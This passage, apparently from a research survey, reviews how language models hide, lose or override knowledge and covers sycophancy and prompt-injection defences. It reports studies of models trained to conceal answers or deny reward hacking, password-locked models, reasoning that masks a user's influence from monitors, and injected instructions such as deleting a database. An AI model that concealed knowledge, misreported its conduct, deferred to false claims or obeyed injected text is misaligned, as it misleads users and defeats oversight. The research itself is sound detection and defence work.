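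Mallen and colleagues noted that a probe trained only on Alice's prompts might learn to predict either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output. Some of their probes in later layers did follow Bob's answers. Jayabahu later reported a more extreme case, in which last-layer probes were inverted. But in the models whose layer-by-layer results showed this reversal, probes trained the same way were perfect at some earlier layer. Mallen and colleagues' finding about middle layers has therefore held up better than the hope that examples of truthful answers are enough to train a probe.

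### Concealed knowledge and unlearned knowledge

A model that gives a wrong answer may be hiding the right one or may have lost it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique to distinguish the two cases. In the police version, an examiner shows a suspect a true detail of the crime among invented ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one.

Dingeto's version uses multiple-choice questions. It first finds a direction in the model's activations, using questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each of these questions, it subtracts the average of the activations at the wrong options from the activations at the correct one. The direction is the mean of these differences. On a new question, the option whose activations lie furthest along that direction counts as the one the model recognises. With four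 options, chance accuracy is 0.25.

| Gemma-2-9B | Recognition of the correct answer | Same measure on questions the model cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to hide its knowledge | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Answers correctly only when given a password | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Before unlearning | 0.85 | – |
| After unlearning | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Unlearning is further training that changes a model's weights to remove knowledge, here about hazardous subjects. Dingeto concludes that the test distinguishes a model that won't answer from one that can't. The model also appears to use what the test detects. When Dingeto added the direction to the activations at a wrong option, Gemma chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

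The low score after unlearning is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. The unlearning method disrupts the model's internal representations of a topic, so a test that reads those representations would fail even if some of the knowledge remained in the weights. Light retraining can bring some of it back, as Dingeto acknowledges, so the knowledge may still be stored but no longer accessible.

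A false passage could lower the score in the same way without changing the weights, by blocking recall or overwriting its result. Removing the passage would then restore the score, whereas an unlearned model has no passage to remove. Dingeto tested models instructed or trained to give wrong answers, but not models given false evidence, so how a misled model would score remains unknown. A high score would support override, although the options could also act as cues.

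### False facts implanted by training

Training can also teach a model false claims. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to convince Llama 3.3 70B of 24 false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. One method used the most persuasive of 20 prompts written by another model. Another trained Llama on 40,000 invented documents, including news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true.

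Prompting and training both led the model to use most of the false claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. The researchers then challenged the model by telling it that it had learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, without telling it the truth. The prompted model gave up the false claim much more often than the trained one. Using probes, the researchers also found that prompted claims looked different in the activations from the model's real knowledge, while most trained claims looked similar to it.

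An honest reporter would therefore be of little use on a model that has thoroughly learned a false claim, because it would report that claim. Claims that contradict basic knowledge were exceptions. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. The model seems to have kept both versions of the law, like the students who remembered seeing both Coke and 7-Up.

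A model can be trained to treat facts in its prompt more like facts it learned in training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by the relevant fact inside a special tag. They then put new false facts in the tag. On simple questions, the model acted on the new fact without mentioning the tag 86% of the time after training on 10,000 facts, compared with 9% for the original model. The original model also often answered in line with the tagged fact, but it nearly always mentioned where the fact had come from.

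Sutradhar and Roger also translated activations from the middle layers into words, using a refinement of the logit lens, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared often when the original model processed a false tagged fact, but rarely in the trained model. Whether a prompt leaves a sign of falsehood in the activations can therefore depend on the model's training. Even when the words appear, they don't identify the right answer. In the main comparison, the original model also processed text written by the trained model, because the original would not itself act as if the fact were true. The result is therefore more about a model reading a falsehood than about one that has accepted it.

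### Reading earlier layers

The simplest way to recover an answer that later layers have overridden or replaced is to read an earlier layer. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer at which a probe achieves at least 95% of its best improvement over chance on trusted examples. In Dingeto's test with Gemma, recognition of the hidden answer was near the level for unknown questions in the early layers, rose to 0.85 at layer 24 of 43, and fell back towards the level for unknown questions near the output.

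Probing too early a layer causes a different error. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple positive statements and tested them on the same kind of statement with a "not" added. At layers 4 to 10, the probes classified almost all the positive statements correctly and almost all the negative ones incorrectly. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. High accuracy on the kind of statement a probe was trained on therefore does not show that a layer is safe to use.

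Probing a different layer does not help if the passage has kept the model from recalling the fact. An earlier layer would not have fixed the reversed readings in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations either, because they were already reversed at the first layer where the probe worked reliably. An auditor also has to choose the layer before knowing the answer, and the best layer for a model that is hiding something may not be the best for one that has read a persuasive falsehood.

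### Training reporters on many misleading contexts

Since the direction that indicates truth can change with the context, another option is to train the probe on many contexts. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that this can work well with correct labels, but without labels it can make things worse. In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when trained on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when trained on all the prompts together.

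It is uncertain how widely such a probe would work. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth probes generally fail on new tasks in three small models, although some pairs of tasks have more in common than others. However, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple factual statements did better on exam questions than probes trained on those questions, so simple, clean training examples may matter as much as variety.

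Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, removed the shared part of the shifts that context causes in a model's activations and found that the rest varied a good deal from one fact to another, so a single correction would not be enough. They also took questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly and asked them again with new wording, formats, contexts or languages. The model was right 83.8% of the time on questions with stable activations and 66.3% on the others. A probe might therefore fail most on the facts that context most easily disturbs.

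The reporter can also be a version of the model itself. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026, *Split Personality Training*) trained a small set of additional weights that are switched on after a model answers, so that the model reviews its own response. They tested this on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and never admit it. The model admitted none of these cases until the additional weights were switched on. It then identified 96.6% of them and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of clean responses. An ordinary Llama model reviewing the same responses caught 46.1%, so signs visible in the responses explain only part of the success.

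In the best version, the additional weights are active while the model reprocesses the whole conversation, so the reviewer may recall things that were not in the original activations. That would help if false text had blocked the model's recall, provided it did not block the reviewer's recall too. A version that left the original activations unchanged was less accurate, at 85% to 87% overall. Dietz and colleagues tested concealment that came from training, so neither version's accuracy shows how well the method would work with a false passage.

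The human simulator problem applies to all these reporters. People can label only the contexts in which they know the truth, so a reporter trained on those labels may learn what a well-informed person would conclude from the text, and then fail on a text that would fool such a person. Researchers can reduce this risk by inventing falsehoods that would convince most readers, but only for questions whose answers are known. Training a model against the reporter is another danger. When Dingeto trained a model to defeat the recognition test, the model's scores on questions it could still answer fell to the level for unknown questions.

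### Asking again without the suspect text

For a fact like Australia's capital, the easiest remedy is to delete the misleading passage and ask again, which requires no access to activations. This usually works, as it did in Dutta and colleagues' fresh conversations, whether the passage hid the fact or overwrote it. If the passage comes after the question, an auditor can get the same effect by reading the activations from before the passage.

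The auditor has to know which text to remove. If a long document contains one false sentence, the auditor could look for it by having the model answer once with each sentence left out, but this would miss a falsehood that appears twice. A change in the answer also shows only that the removed sentence influenced it, not that the sentence was false. If an accurate report of the 2026 World Cup final were deleted, a model trained before the match would name an earlier champion.

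Deleting suspect text fails when the answer depends on that text. Suppose that a patient's file contains a correct blood test and a doctor's mistaken note about what it means. Without the file, a model has no basis for a diagnosis. If the auditor removes only the note, the model can use the blood test, but the auditor must already suspect the note. If the error is instead an altered figure in the blood test, removing the test also removes the evidence the model needs. The same problem arises with the vault, where the proposed actions make the footage misleading but are also the only evidence that anyone will tamper with the camera. Without them, the predictor cannot fall back on its weights, which contain no information about where this particular diamond is.

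In such cases the auditor has to keep the text but change how the model uses it. One way is to write the first words of the answer and let the model continue. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Methods that supplied the opening words were the most effective at revealing the secrets in every setting. Fouilhé and colleagues' opening, "Of course, the capital of," worked in much the same way when the context contained a false passage. But an opening that leads a model to rely on its memory could also lead it to ignore the blood test. The auditor needs the model to use the true parts of the file and disregard the false ones, but can't show it which parts are true just by choosing the opening words.

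## Consequences for reducing sycophancy

A user who believes that Sydney is Australia's capital may say so while asking a question. Developers can't delete users' statements the way an auditor can delete a suspect passage, because many of them are true and the model needs them. They have to change how the model responds to false claims, and the right change depends on whether the model retrieved Canberra but answered Sydney to agree with the user, or used the claim as evidence and revised its answer.

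Current models still give in to users, though some do so rarely. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) showed models correct student solutions to problems in statics (the study of forces in structures at rest), each with a message from the student saying the solution was wrong. Commercial models rejected the correct solution on 12.4% of the problems they had solved themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, at 25.5%, and Gemini 4 Argon least often, at 1.6%.

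### The same claim from different sources

Researchers usually trace sycophancy to training on human ratings, since people tend to rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them. If models agree to please the user, a false claim should have less effect when it comes from someone else. Shapira and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. They planted the wrong option that another model found most plausible on exam questions that each model answered correctly.

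The prompts attributed the planted answer to the user, to a third party with no stated expertise, to an expert such as a professor, or to a reference work such as a textbook. In another condition, the model called a lookup tool, which returned the wrong answer. The models followed the credible sources far more often than the user, and the user more often than the third party. The tool was especially persuasive, but most models shifted nearly as far toward the wrong answer when the user merely said that a tool had given it.

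The researchers also described a source as having been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The higher the stated accuracy, the more often the models followed it. How far a model should move depends on how confident it was to begin with. Suppose it gives Canberra a probability of 95% and Sydney 3%, and a source that is right 90% of the time says Sydney. If the source spreads its errors evenly over three wrong cities, it says Sydney about 3.3% of the time when the answer is Canberra. By Bayes' rule, the odds of Canberra against Sydney are then

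(0.95 × 0.033) / (0.03 × 0.90) ≈ 1.2

The model should still favour Canberra, but only slightly. If the source were right half the time, the odds would be about 11 to 1. It can therefore be reasonable to follow a 90% accurate source even when the source is wrong.

In another test, the user and a second source each backed a different wrong option. When the models changed their answers, they more often chose the option supported by the source presented as more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin.

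*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that most of the shift toward wrong answers that researchers attribute to peer pressure remained when the prompt asserted the wrong answer without saying who held it. Repeating one wrong answer could be more persuasive than adding more speakers. This suggests that models respond to apparent evidence but weigh it poorly, since repeating a claim adds no evidence for it.

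The user does have some special influence. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for probabilities on uncertain questions, such as how a negotiation would end. They compared the effect of a belief when a named third party held it and when the user stated it. Attributing the belief to the user rather than the third party multiplied the odds of the predicted outcome by a further 1.07 on average in Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 1.9 in the small model Llama 3.2 3B. Models mostly have no stored answer to these questions, but the result agrees with the gap that Shapira and colleagues found between the user and the third party without credentials.

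### Answers that the user cannot see

Psychologists distinguish between conforming to be accepted by a group (normative influence) and conforming because one treats the group's judgments as evidence (informational influence). *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) applies this distinction to models and reports that normative influence affects them too.

Shapira and colleagues looked for something similar by changing who would see the answer. They told the models either that the user would see it and could reply, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted answers by about the same amount in both cases. To check that the models had understood, the researchers asked them who would receive the answer and added a game in which the best choice depended on whether the user would see it.

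This is evidence that models don't tailor their factual answers to whoever is reading. However, both versions of the prompt said that only factual correctness would affect the score, which may have removed any reason to please a user who could see the answer. Training on human ratings could also have produced a habit of agreeing regardless of the audience.

The result also leaves open whether the model recalled the correct answer. In Pandey's experiments, models seemed to register a user's error and agree anyway. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that in Llama-3.1-8B the user's opinion reached the answer position at around layer 12, before the model began to select an option at layer 17. The opinion therefore influenced the selection from the start, rather than replacing a choice the model had already made. But the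 model could still have represented the correct answer at an earlier position in the text.

Chen and colleagues also found that a challenge such as "Are you sure?", which doesn't suggest an answer, worked through different attention heads. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that such empty challenges lead models to abandon correct answers but do not help them correct wrong ones. A model could therefore ignore these challenges with little loss of accuracy, but it could miss a correction if it ignored a claim that contains information.

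### Two models with the same sycophancy score

Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. When a user makes a false claim about each of those 800, both models switch to the user's answer on 160, so both have a sycophancy score of 20%. On the other 200 questions, a reliable source supplies the right answer. Model A accepts 180 of these corrections and model B accepts 40.

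| | Model A | Model B | Model A, made less responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers kept after a false claim | 640 of 800 | 640 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| Wrong answers fixed after a true correction | 180 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Correct at the end | 820 | 680 | 820 |

A and B would get the same score on a sycophancy test, although A ends with 140 more correct answers. The last column shows what might happen if developers made A less responsive to context in general. Its sycophancy score falls from 20% to 5%, but it gives no more correct answers than before.

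Let *a* be the share of questions the model first gets right, *s* its sycophancy rate and *u* the share of true corrections it accepts. Then

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*u*

A remedy improves accuracy only if *a* times the fall in *s* is greater than (1 − *a*) times the fall in *u*. The formula assumes that the model is given a false claim whenever it is right and a true one whenever it is wrong. In practice the mix of true and false claims will differ, and developers would have to estimate it for each use.

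Shapira and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on equal numbers of questions that each model had previously answered correctly and incorrectly. They paired the correctly answered questions with false claims and the others with true claims. Opus adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and Sonnet in 78%. When the claim came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Since half the claims were true, Opus can have accepted at most 54% of the true claims from trustworthy sources, while Sonnet must have accepted at least 96% of the false ones. Opus's low rate therefore partly reflects a general reluctance to change its answers.

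Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, found the same trade-off in 23 open models that read the answers of other models. They tested five methods that ask for an immediate answer. The results fell close to a single line, with models that kept more of their own correct answers accepting fewer correct answers from their peers. On general exam questions, the best published method raised the share of correct answers kept by 7.9 points but lowered the share of correct peer answers accepted by 15.3 points. By the formula above, this method would improve accuracy only for a model that is right on its own more than about 66% of the time.

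### Instructions and pruned weights

The simplest way to reduce sycophancy is to instruct the model against it. Shapira and colleagues told models to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether a user's claim was correct. In one test, this reduced Llama-3.1-8B's sycophancy rate from 57% to 22%. But it also made the model less likely to report its knowledge even when nobody was misleading it, lowering its accuracy on trivia questions that contained no user claim from 62% to 37%. The instruction barely reduced sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B.

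Instructions and steering that made models adopt the user's answers less often also made them adopt answers from credible sources less often. The two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones).

To find out whether the two behaviours share a mechanism, the researchers removed some of the weights behind sycophancy. They gave each weight *w* a score,

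score(*w*) = −*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*

averaged over 512 sycophantic responses. Here ℓ is the model's loss, which is higher when the model finds a response less likely, so the score estimates how much less likely the sycophantic responses would become if *w* were zero. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero, out of billions.

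On new questions, this reduced how often the models gave in, from 57% to 38% for Llama and from 51% to 29% for Qwen. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Most other abilities changed little.

However, the models also became less responsive to credible sources, which had played no part in choosing the weights. The researchers measured how far a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it supported:

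| | Before pruning | After pruning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: false claim from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 35% |
| Llama: true claim from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 53% |
| Qwen: false claim from the user | 16.37 | 9.42 | 42% |
| Qwen: true claim from a reliable source | 24.86 | 18.72 | 25% |

Pruning weakened useful updating more than sycophancy in Llama, but weakened sycophancy more in Qwen, so the balance between benefit and harm depends on the model.

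When the researchers selected weights using only claims from reliable sources, 39% of the selected weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen were also among those selected for sycophancy. Selecting for sycophancy again with new examples gave overlaps of 85% and 70%. The overlap with weights selected for recalling trivia was about 1%, so the pruned weights seem to transmit the influence of claims rather than store the facts themselves.

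Pruning doesn't add correct answers to a model, so when a pruned model answers correctly despite a false claim in its context, the answer comes from knowledge it already had. This result is compatible with both override and blocked recall.

### Separate directions for facts and opinions

Steering may work better if it treats different kinds of sycophancy separately. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared factual sycophancy with opinion sycophancy, in which a model gives up a neutral position to endorse the user's view. They computed a steering direction for each kind from the difference between the average activations of sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies.

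The two directions were closely aligned in Gemma-3-12B (cosine 0.84) but almost unrelated in Llama-3.1-8B (cosine −0.11). A probe trained on factual sycophancy in Llama also did poorly on opinion sycophancy, with an AUROC of 0.61.

Baez and colleagues then steered Llama with either one combined direction or both directions at separately chosen strengths. The combined direction reduced factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14%. The separate directions reduced factual sycophancy only slightly further, to 9%, but opinion sycophancy to 7%. Part of this gain may come from having two strengths to adjust instead of one.

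In the factual conversations, a scripted reply corrected the user's false claim before the user pushed back. A steered model could therefore hold its position by relying on the correction in the prompt, without recalling anything from its weights. So the experiment tests whether steering changes what the model reports, not whether it restores access to knowledge. Baez and colleagues also did not test whether the steered model still accepted true corrections.

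In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) computed one direction for giving in to unsupported pressure and another for accepting good evidence. The two had a cosine similarity of about 0.6, so steering against one would usually weaken the other. Removing the part they shared doubled the number of steering settings that improved the acceptance of evidence without increasing sycophancy, but only from 5 to 10 out of 36.

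### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking a model to reason before it answers gives it another chance to recall the correct answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six older models. The table shows how often each model adopted the user's wrong suggestion on objective questions it had originally answered correctly.

| Model | Immediate answer | Answer after reasoning |
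|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% |

Reasoning helped every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which became about twice as likely to adopt the user's answer.

Reasoning can also hide sycophancy. When the open models still gave in on objective questions, their reasoning most often supported another answer, or none, and their conclusion then switched to the user's. If the reasoning had reached the correct answer, this switch is a visible override. Less often, the models made calculation errors or invented facts that supported the user's answer. A reader who trusts such an argument would be more misled than by a wrong answer given without reasoning.

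Feng and colleagues tracked the change inside the three open models with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens trained to give more reliable readings from earlier layers. In cases that reasoning corrected, the models first leaned towards the user's answer and then moved back to their own. The researchers had grouped the cases by final answer, which largely determines where the readings end but not where they begin. So a model that leans towards the user's answer early on can still reach the correct one. The written reasoning in these cases rarely mentioned the user's suggestion, so a monitor that read only the text would often miss its influence.

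Reasoning was also the only method in Hussain and Nielbo's study that improved both measures. On exam subjects where the models could work out the answers, it raised the share of correct answers kept by 7.2 points and the share of correct peer answers accepted by 9.6. On short factual questions that depend on recall, it improved one measure but worsened the other. Reasoning will probably help least with simple stored facts, such as the capital of Australia, because a model cannot derive them.

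### When sycophancy appears in training

After a base model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further on example responses (supervised fine-tuning) and then on judgments of which responses are better (preference training). In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three model families at each of these stages. In one test, they challenged correct answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly elaborate rebuttals and measured how often the models changed to a wrong answer.

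| Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

The base models, which had not yet been trained on human preferences, gave in to the rebuttals most often. This fits the view that factual sycophancy is in-context updating, since a model that only predicts text may learn to follow a confident claim with agreement. It also agrees with Kumarappan and Mujoo's results on base models. But some of the rebuttals included justifications and citations, so the models were responding partly to apparent evidence.

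Sycophancy about opinions and personal matters, by contrast, was higher in the final models than in the base models, and much of the increase appeared by the end of fine-tuning. Across all three kinds of test, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. But these were small models, and larger models that had already gone through preference training had written much of their fine-tuning data. Human preferences may therefore have affected them indirectly.

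Yang and colleagues also used a sycophancy direction to score the training data. Fine-tuning and preference examples had similar average scores in two of the three families, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The direction came from questions about opinions, and Baez and colleagues found that the opinion and factual directions were almost unrelated in Llama 3.1, the family Tülu 3 is built on. These scores may therefore be of little use for finding the source of Tülu 3's factual sycophancy.

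### Training models to resist unsupported claims

Even if sycophancy begins early, later training can reduce it. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains a model to answer a question the same way whether or not it contains a user's wrong suggestion. The target is the model's own answer to the plain question, so the method teaches no new facts. But a model could meet this target by ignoring every suggestion, including true ones. The paper measures general ability on questions without suggestions, which would not reveal this problem.

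Ma and colleagues measured both effects after using direct preference optimisation to train Llama-3.1-8B to keep correct answers under pressure. On fact-checking questions, the trained model gave in 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also accepted corrections backed by evidence 53.7 points less often. Llama had originally answered about 63% of these questions correctly, so by the formula above, the gain and the loss are each roughly 20 points and almost cancel. Its accuracy without any feedback also fell by 7 points.

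Training a model to give in less often does not always make it less willing to accept corrections. On questions about less well-known people and things, the same kind of training reduced the rate of giving in by 41.9 points and raised the acceptance of corrections by 9.6 points. On the fact-checking questions, training on both goals together reduced the rate of giving in by 26.4 points with almost no change in the acceptance of corrections. However, joint training failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of four models and four datasets.

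These results do not show whether training changed what the models recalled. Pandey's experiments are more informative. Training made the models agree less with mistaken users but barely changed their internal signal of an error, so it seems to have changed the answers those models gave rather than restored lost knowledge.

Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to give probabilities consistent with its own earlier estimates and Bayes' rule. Training reduced by about 90% the extra influence a belief had when it came from the user rather than a third party. But the third party's belief, which had almost no influence before training, had a substantial influence afterward, so the total influence of the user's belief fell by only a third.

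## Consequences for defences against prompt injection

An attacker who controls a web page or an email can plant a false claim in it, such as that Sydney is Australia's capital, or an instruction, such as to forward the user's emails to a stranger. The false claim conflicts with what the model learned in training, while the instruction conflicts with the task the user set.

Whether context hides or overwrites knowledge matters when the injected text contains a false fact, at least if the model knew the true one. It matters less when the text contains instructions, because the user's request is still in the prompt word for word after the model reads them. A model that abandons the request still has it available but does not act on it. Similarly, the models in Chattaraj and Raj's experiments could not report values that were still in the prompt.

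An injected instruction can also cause damage without displacing the user's task. In an example from *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to delete a database. An agent (a model that can operate software tools) might write the summary and also delete the database.

### False passages in search results

Many applications search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters in this setting. For each of 532 questions, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in a passage with a wrong one, usually of the same kind, and mixed the passage with four others that didn't contain the correct answer.

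Told to decline if the passages were insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of these questions without a relevant passage, but 41.6% with the edited passage. They were checking whether the passages contained an answer, which does not protect against a passage that contains a false one.

Setiawan tried five ways of prompting or checking the models. Across all five, the models gave 2,350 answers when shown misleading passages. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted answer, 36.2% gave some other wrong answer and 4.3% were correct. The correct answers probably came mostly from the models' weights, since the passages had been edited to remove them, though the editing sometimes left a clue such as an abbreviation.

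The figures don't show that the misleading context overwrote any knowledge, although Setiawan describes it as overwriting the models' ability to answer. Without passages, the models answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly, partly because they often declined. For most of the questions, the models may have had no knowledge to hide or overwrite. The prompts also told the models to use only the passages, so a model that repeated the planted answer was often following instructions.

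### Comparing answers with and without the passages

One of Setiawan's checks runs each question twice, with and without the passages. If the model gives confident but conflicting answers, the system declines to answer. If the model has no confident answer without the passages, the system keeps the answer based on them. The run without passages avoids their effects, as any fresh question does, but it helps only if the model has learned the fact.

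One test question is "Who is president of India?" In the original passage, Ram Nath Kovind took office on 25 July 2017, and the edited passage replaces his name with Jaime Jarrín. Suppose a model trained before 2022 answers "Jarrín" with the passages and "Kovind" without them. Because the answers conflict, the system declines to answer and doesn't pass on the falsehood.

Now suppose the search finds an accurate page reporting that Droupadi Murmu became president on 25 July 2022. The same model answers "Murmu" with the page and "Kovind" without it. The system detects the same kind of conflict and rejects a correct update. If the search instead returns an old page that names Kovind, the two answers agree and the system returns out-of-date information.

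In Setiawan's tests, this check reduced how often the models answered when given misleading passages, from 41.6% to 13.3%. However, it also rejected 49.8% of the correct answers that the models gave from accurate passages. At these rates, if one question in 100 came with a misleading passage and the model answered half of the others correctly, then in 10,000 questions the check would stop about 28 answers based on misleading passages and discard about 2,500 correct ones.

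The models' poor memory seems to cause most of this loss. Another version of the check uses a separate classifier to judge whether any passage contradicts the answer the model gave from memory. With Llama-3.1-8B on one of the two question sets, this version rejected 30.5% of the correct answers. When Setiawan gave the classifier the true answer instead of the model's own, it rejected only 1.1%, while the rate of answering under misleading passages barely changed (7.4% and 6.9%). A real system wouldn't have the true answer, but the result suggests that the check would reject far fewer correct answers if the model knew more. It would still reject genuine updates.

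### Other sources and their origins

A system can also look for evidence outside both the passage and the model. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify a passage as misinformation. On simple factual errors, Qwen2.5-72B detected 57% when its knowledge included the true fact and 44% when it didn't. Looking up descriptions of the passage's main subjects in an external source raised the detection rate by 6.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 20.6% for Gemma-2-9B.

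These rates cover only false passages, so a model that labelled every passage misinformation would score 100%. That may be why the small Qwen2.5-3B flagged 73% of the simple errors and the larger Qwen2.5-7B only 14%.

More sources help only if their errors are independent. Suppose that each of three pages has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

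3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or about 3%. If all three copied the same page, it is still 10%. An attacker can create such copies. Setiawan cites work by Zou and colleagues in which five planted passages per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time.

A model could distinguish the two cases about India by weighing provenance, or where a text comes from. A recent page from the Indian government should outweigh the model's older training, but an anonymous page should not. The software that fetched the page has to supply its provenance, because anyone can label a page official and models already give extra weight to anything presented as a tool's result.

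### Training models to rank instructions

To defend against injected instructions, developers train models to rank the sources of the text they read. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction's privilege as its level of authority, which depends on how much the system's designer trusts its source. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more privilege. Typically the developer's instructions rank highest, then the user's, then anything in a document or tool result. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives documents and tool results no authority to issue instructions.

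The training needs examples with and without conflicting instructions. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) used another model to rewrite half of the user requests so that they conflicted with the developer's instructions, then rewarded the model being trained for working out which instruction took priority. A model that saw only conflicts could learn to distrust users in general, much as training against sycophancy can make a model reject true corrections.

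The model also has to judge a text's authority by its position in the prompt, not by any authority the text claims. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for this kind of training, includes an attack written to look like a system instruction with a higher priority than the real one.

Ranking instructions can work well on fixed tests. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports that Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, let fewer than 5% of attacks succeed on earlier benchmarks. But *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) examined models' internal activity and found that a trained model can still give too much weight to the lower-ranked request.

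Ranking instructions by priority does not stop a model from accepting false claims. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" contains no instruction, so a model that ignores every instruction in a document can still treat its claims as true. Developers could also train the model to disregard the claims in documents, but then it could not use documents to answer questions.

### Detecting a change of task from activations

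A monitor can also look for signs of an injected instruction in the model's activations. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, recorded a model's activations at the last token twice, first after the user's request alone and then after the request together with the retrieved text. They trained a linear probe on the difference:

change = activations(request + text) − activations(request)

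Whatever the request contributes equally to both readings cancels out, leaving the effect of the retrieved text. The researchers trained the probe on harmless tasks hidden in paragraphs, such as trivia questions, and tested it on malicious ones. With a well-chosen layer, its AUROC was 0.99 or higher for all six models. On a harder private dataset with longer documents, code and subtler wording, the AUROC fell to 0.934 for the one model they tested, and rose to 0.989 after retraining.

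In a related test, the readings were about as high when the model ignored the injected task as when it carried out the task. The method therefore detects that the text contains something like an instruction, but not whether the model is still doing the user's task.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended this to agents that work through many steps. The researchers used eight open models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters and AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates applications such as banking and office email. Their probes read the activations just before the agent responds and predict whether the latest tool result contains an injection. AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 on applications, attacks and agent instructions that were all absent from the probes' training data. These figures are slightly optimistic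 because the researchers used the test results to choose the best layer for each model.

Agents often obeyed the injection even when the probe detected it. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap, and it resembles Pandey's account of models that register a user's error and agree anyway. Dong and colleagues' defence starts the agent's reasoning with a short warning about injections whenever the probe's score is high. In difficult test settings, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. The injected text was still in the prompt, so the agents could still resist it after reading it.

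### False alarms

A probe can have a high AUROC and still be poor at detecting injections. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained a classifier with no access to the model, using only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the prompt and tool results. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on the usual test. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable moments and make tool results longer, so a probe can score well by detecting position and length.

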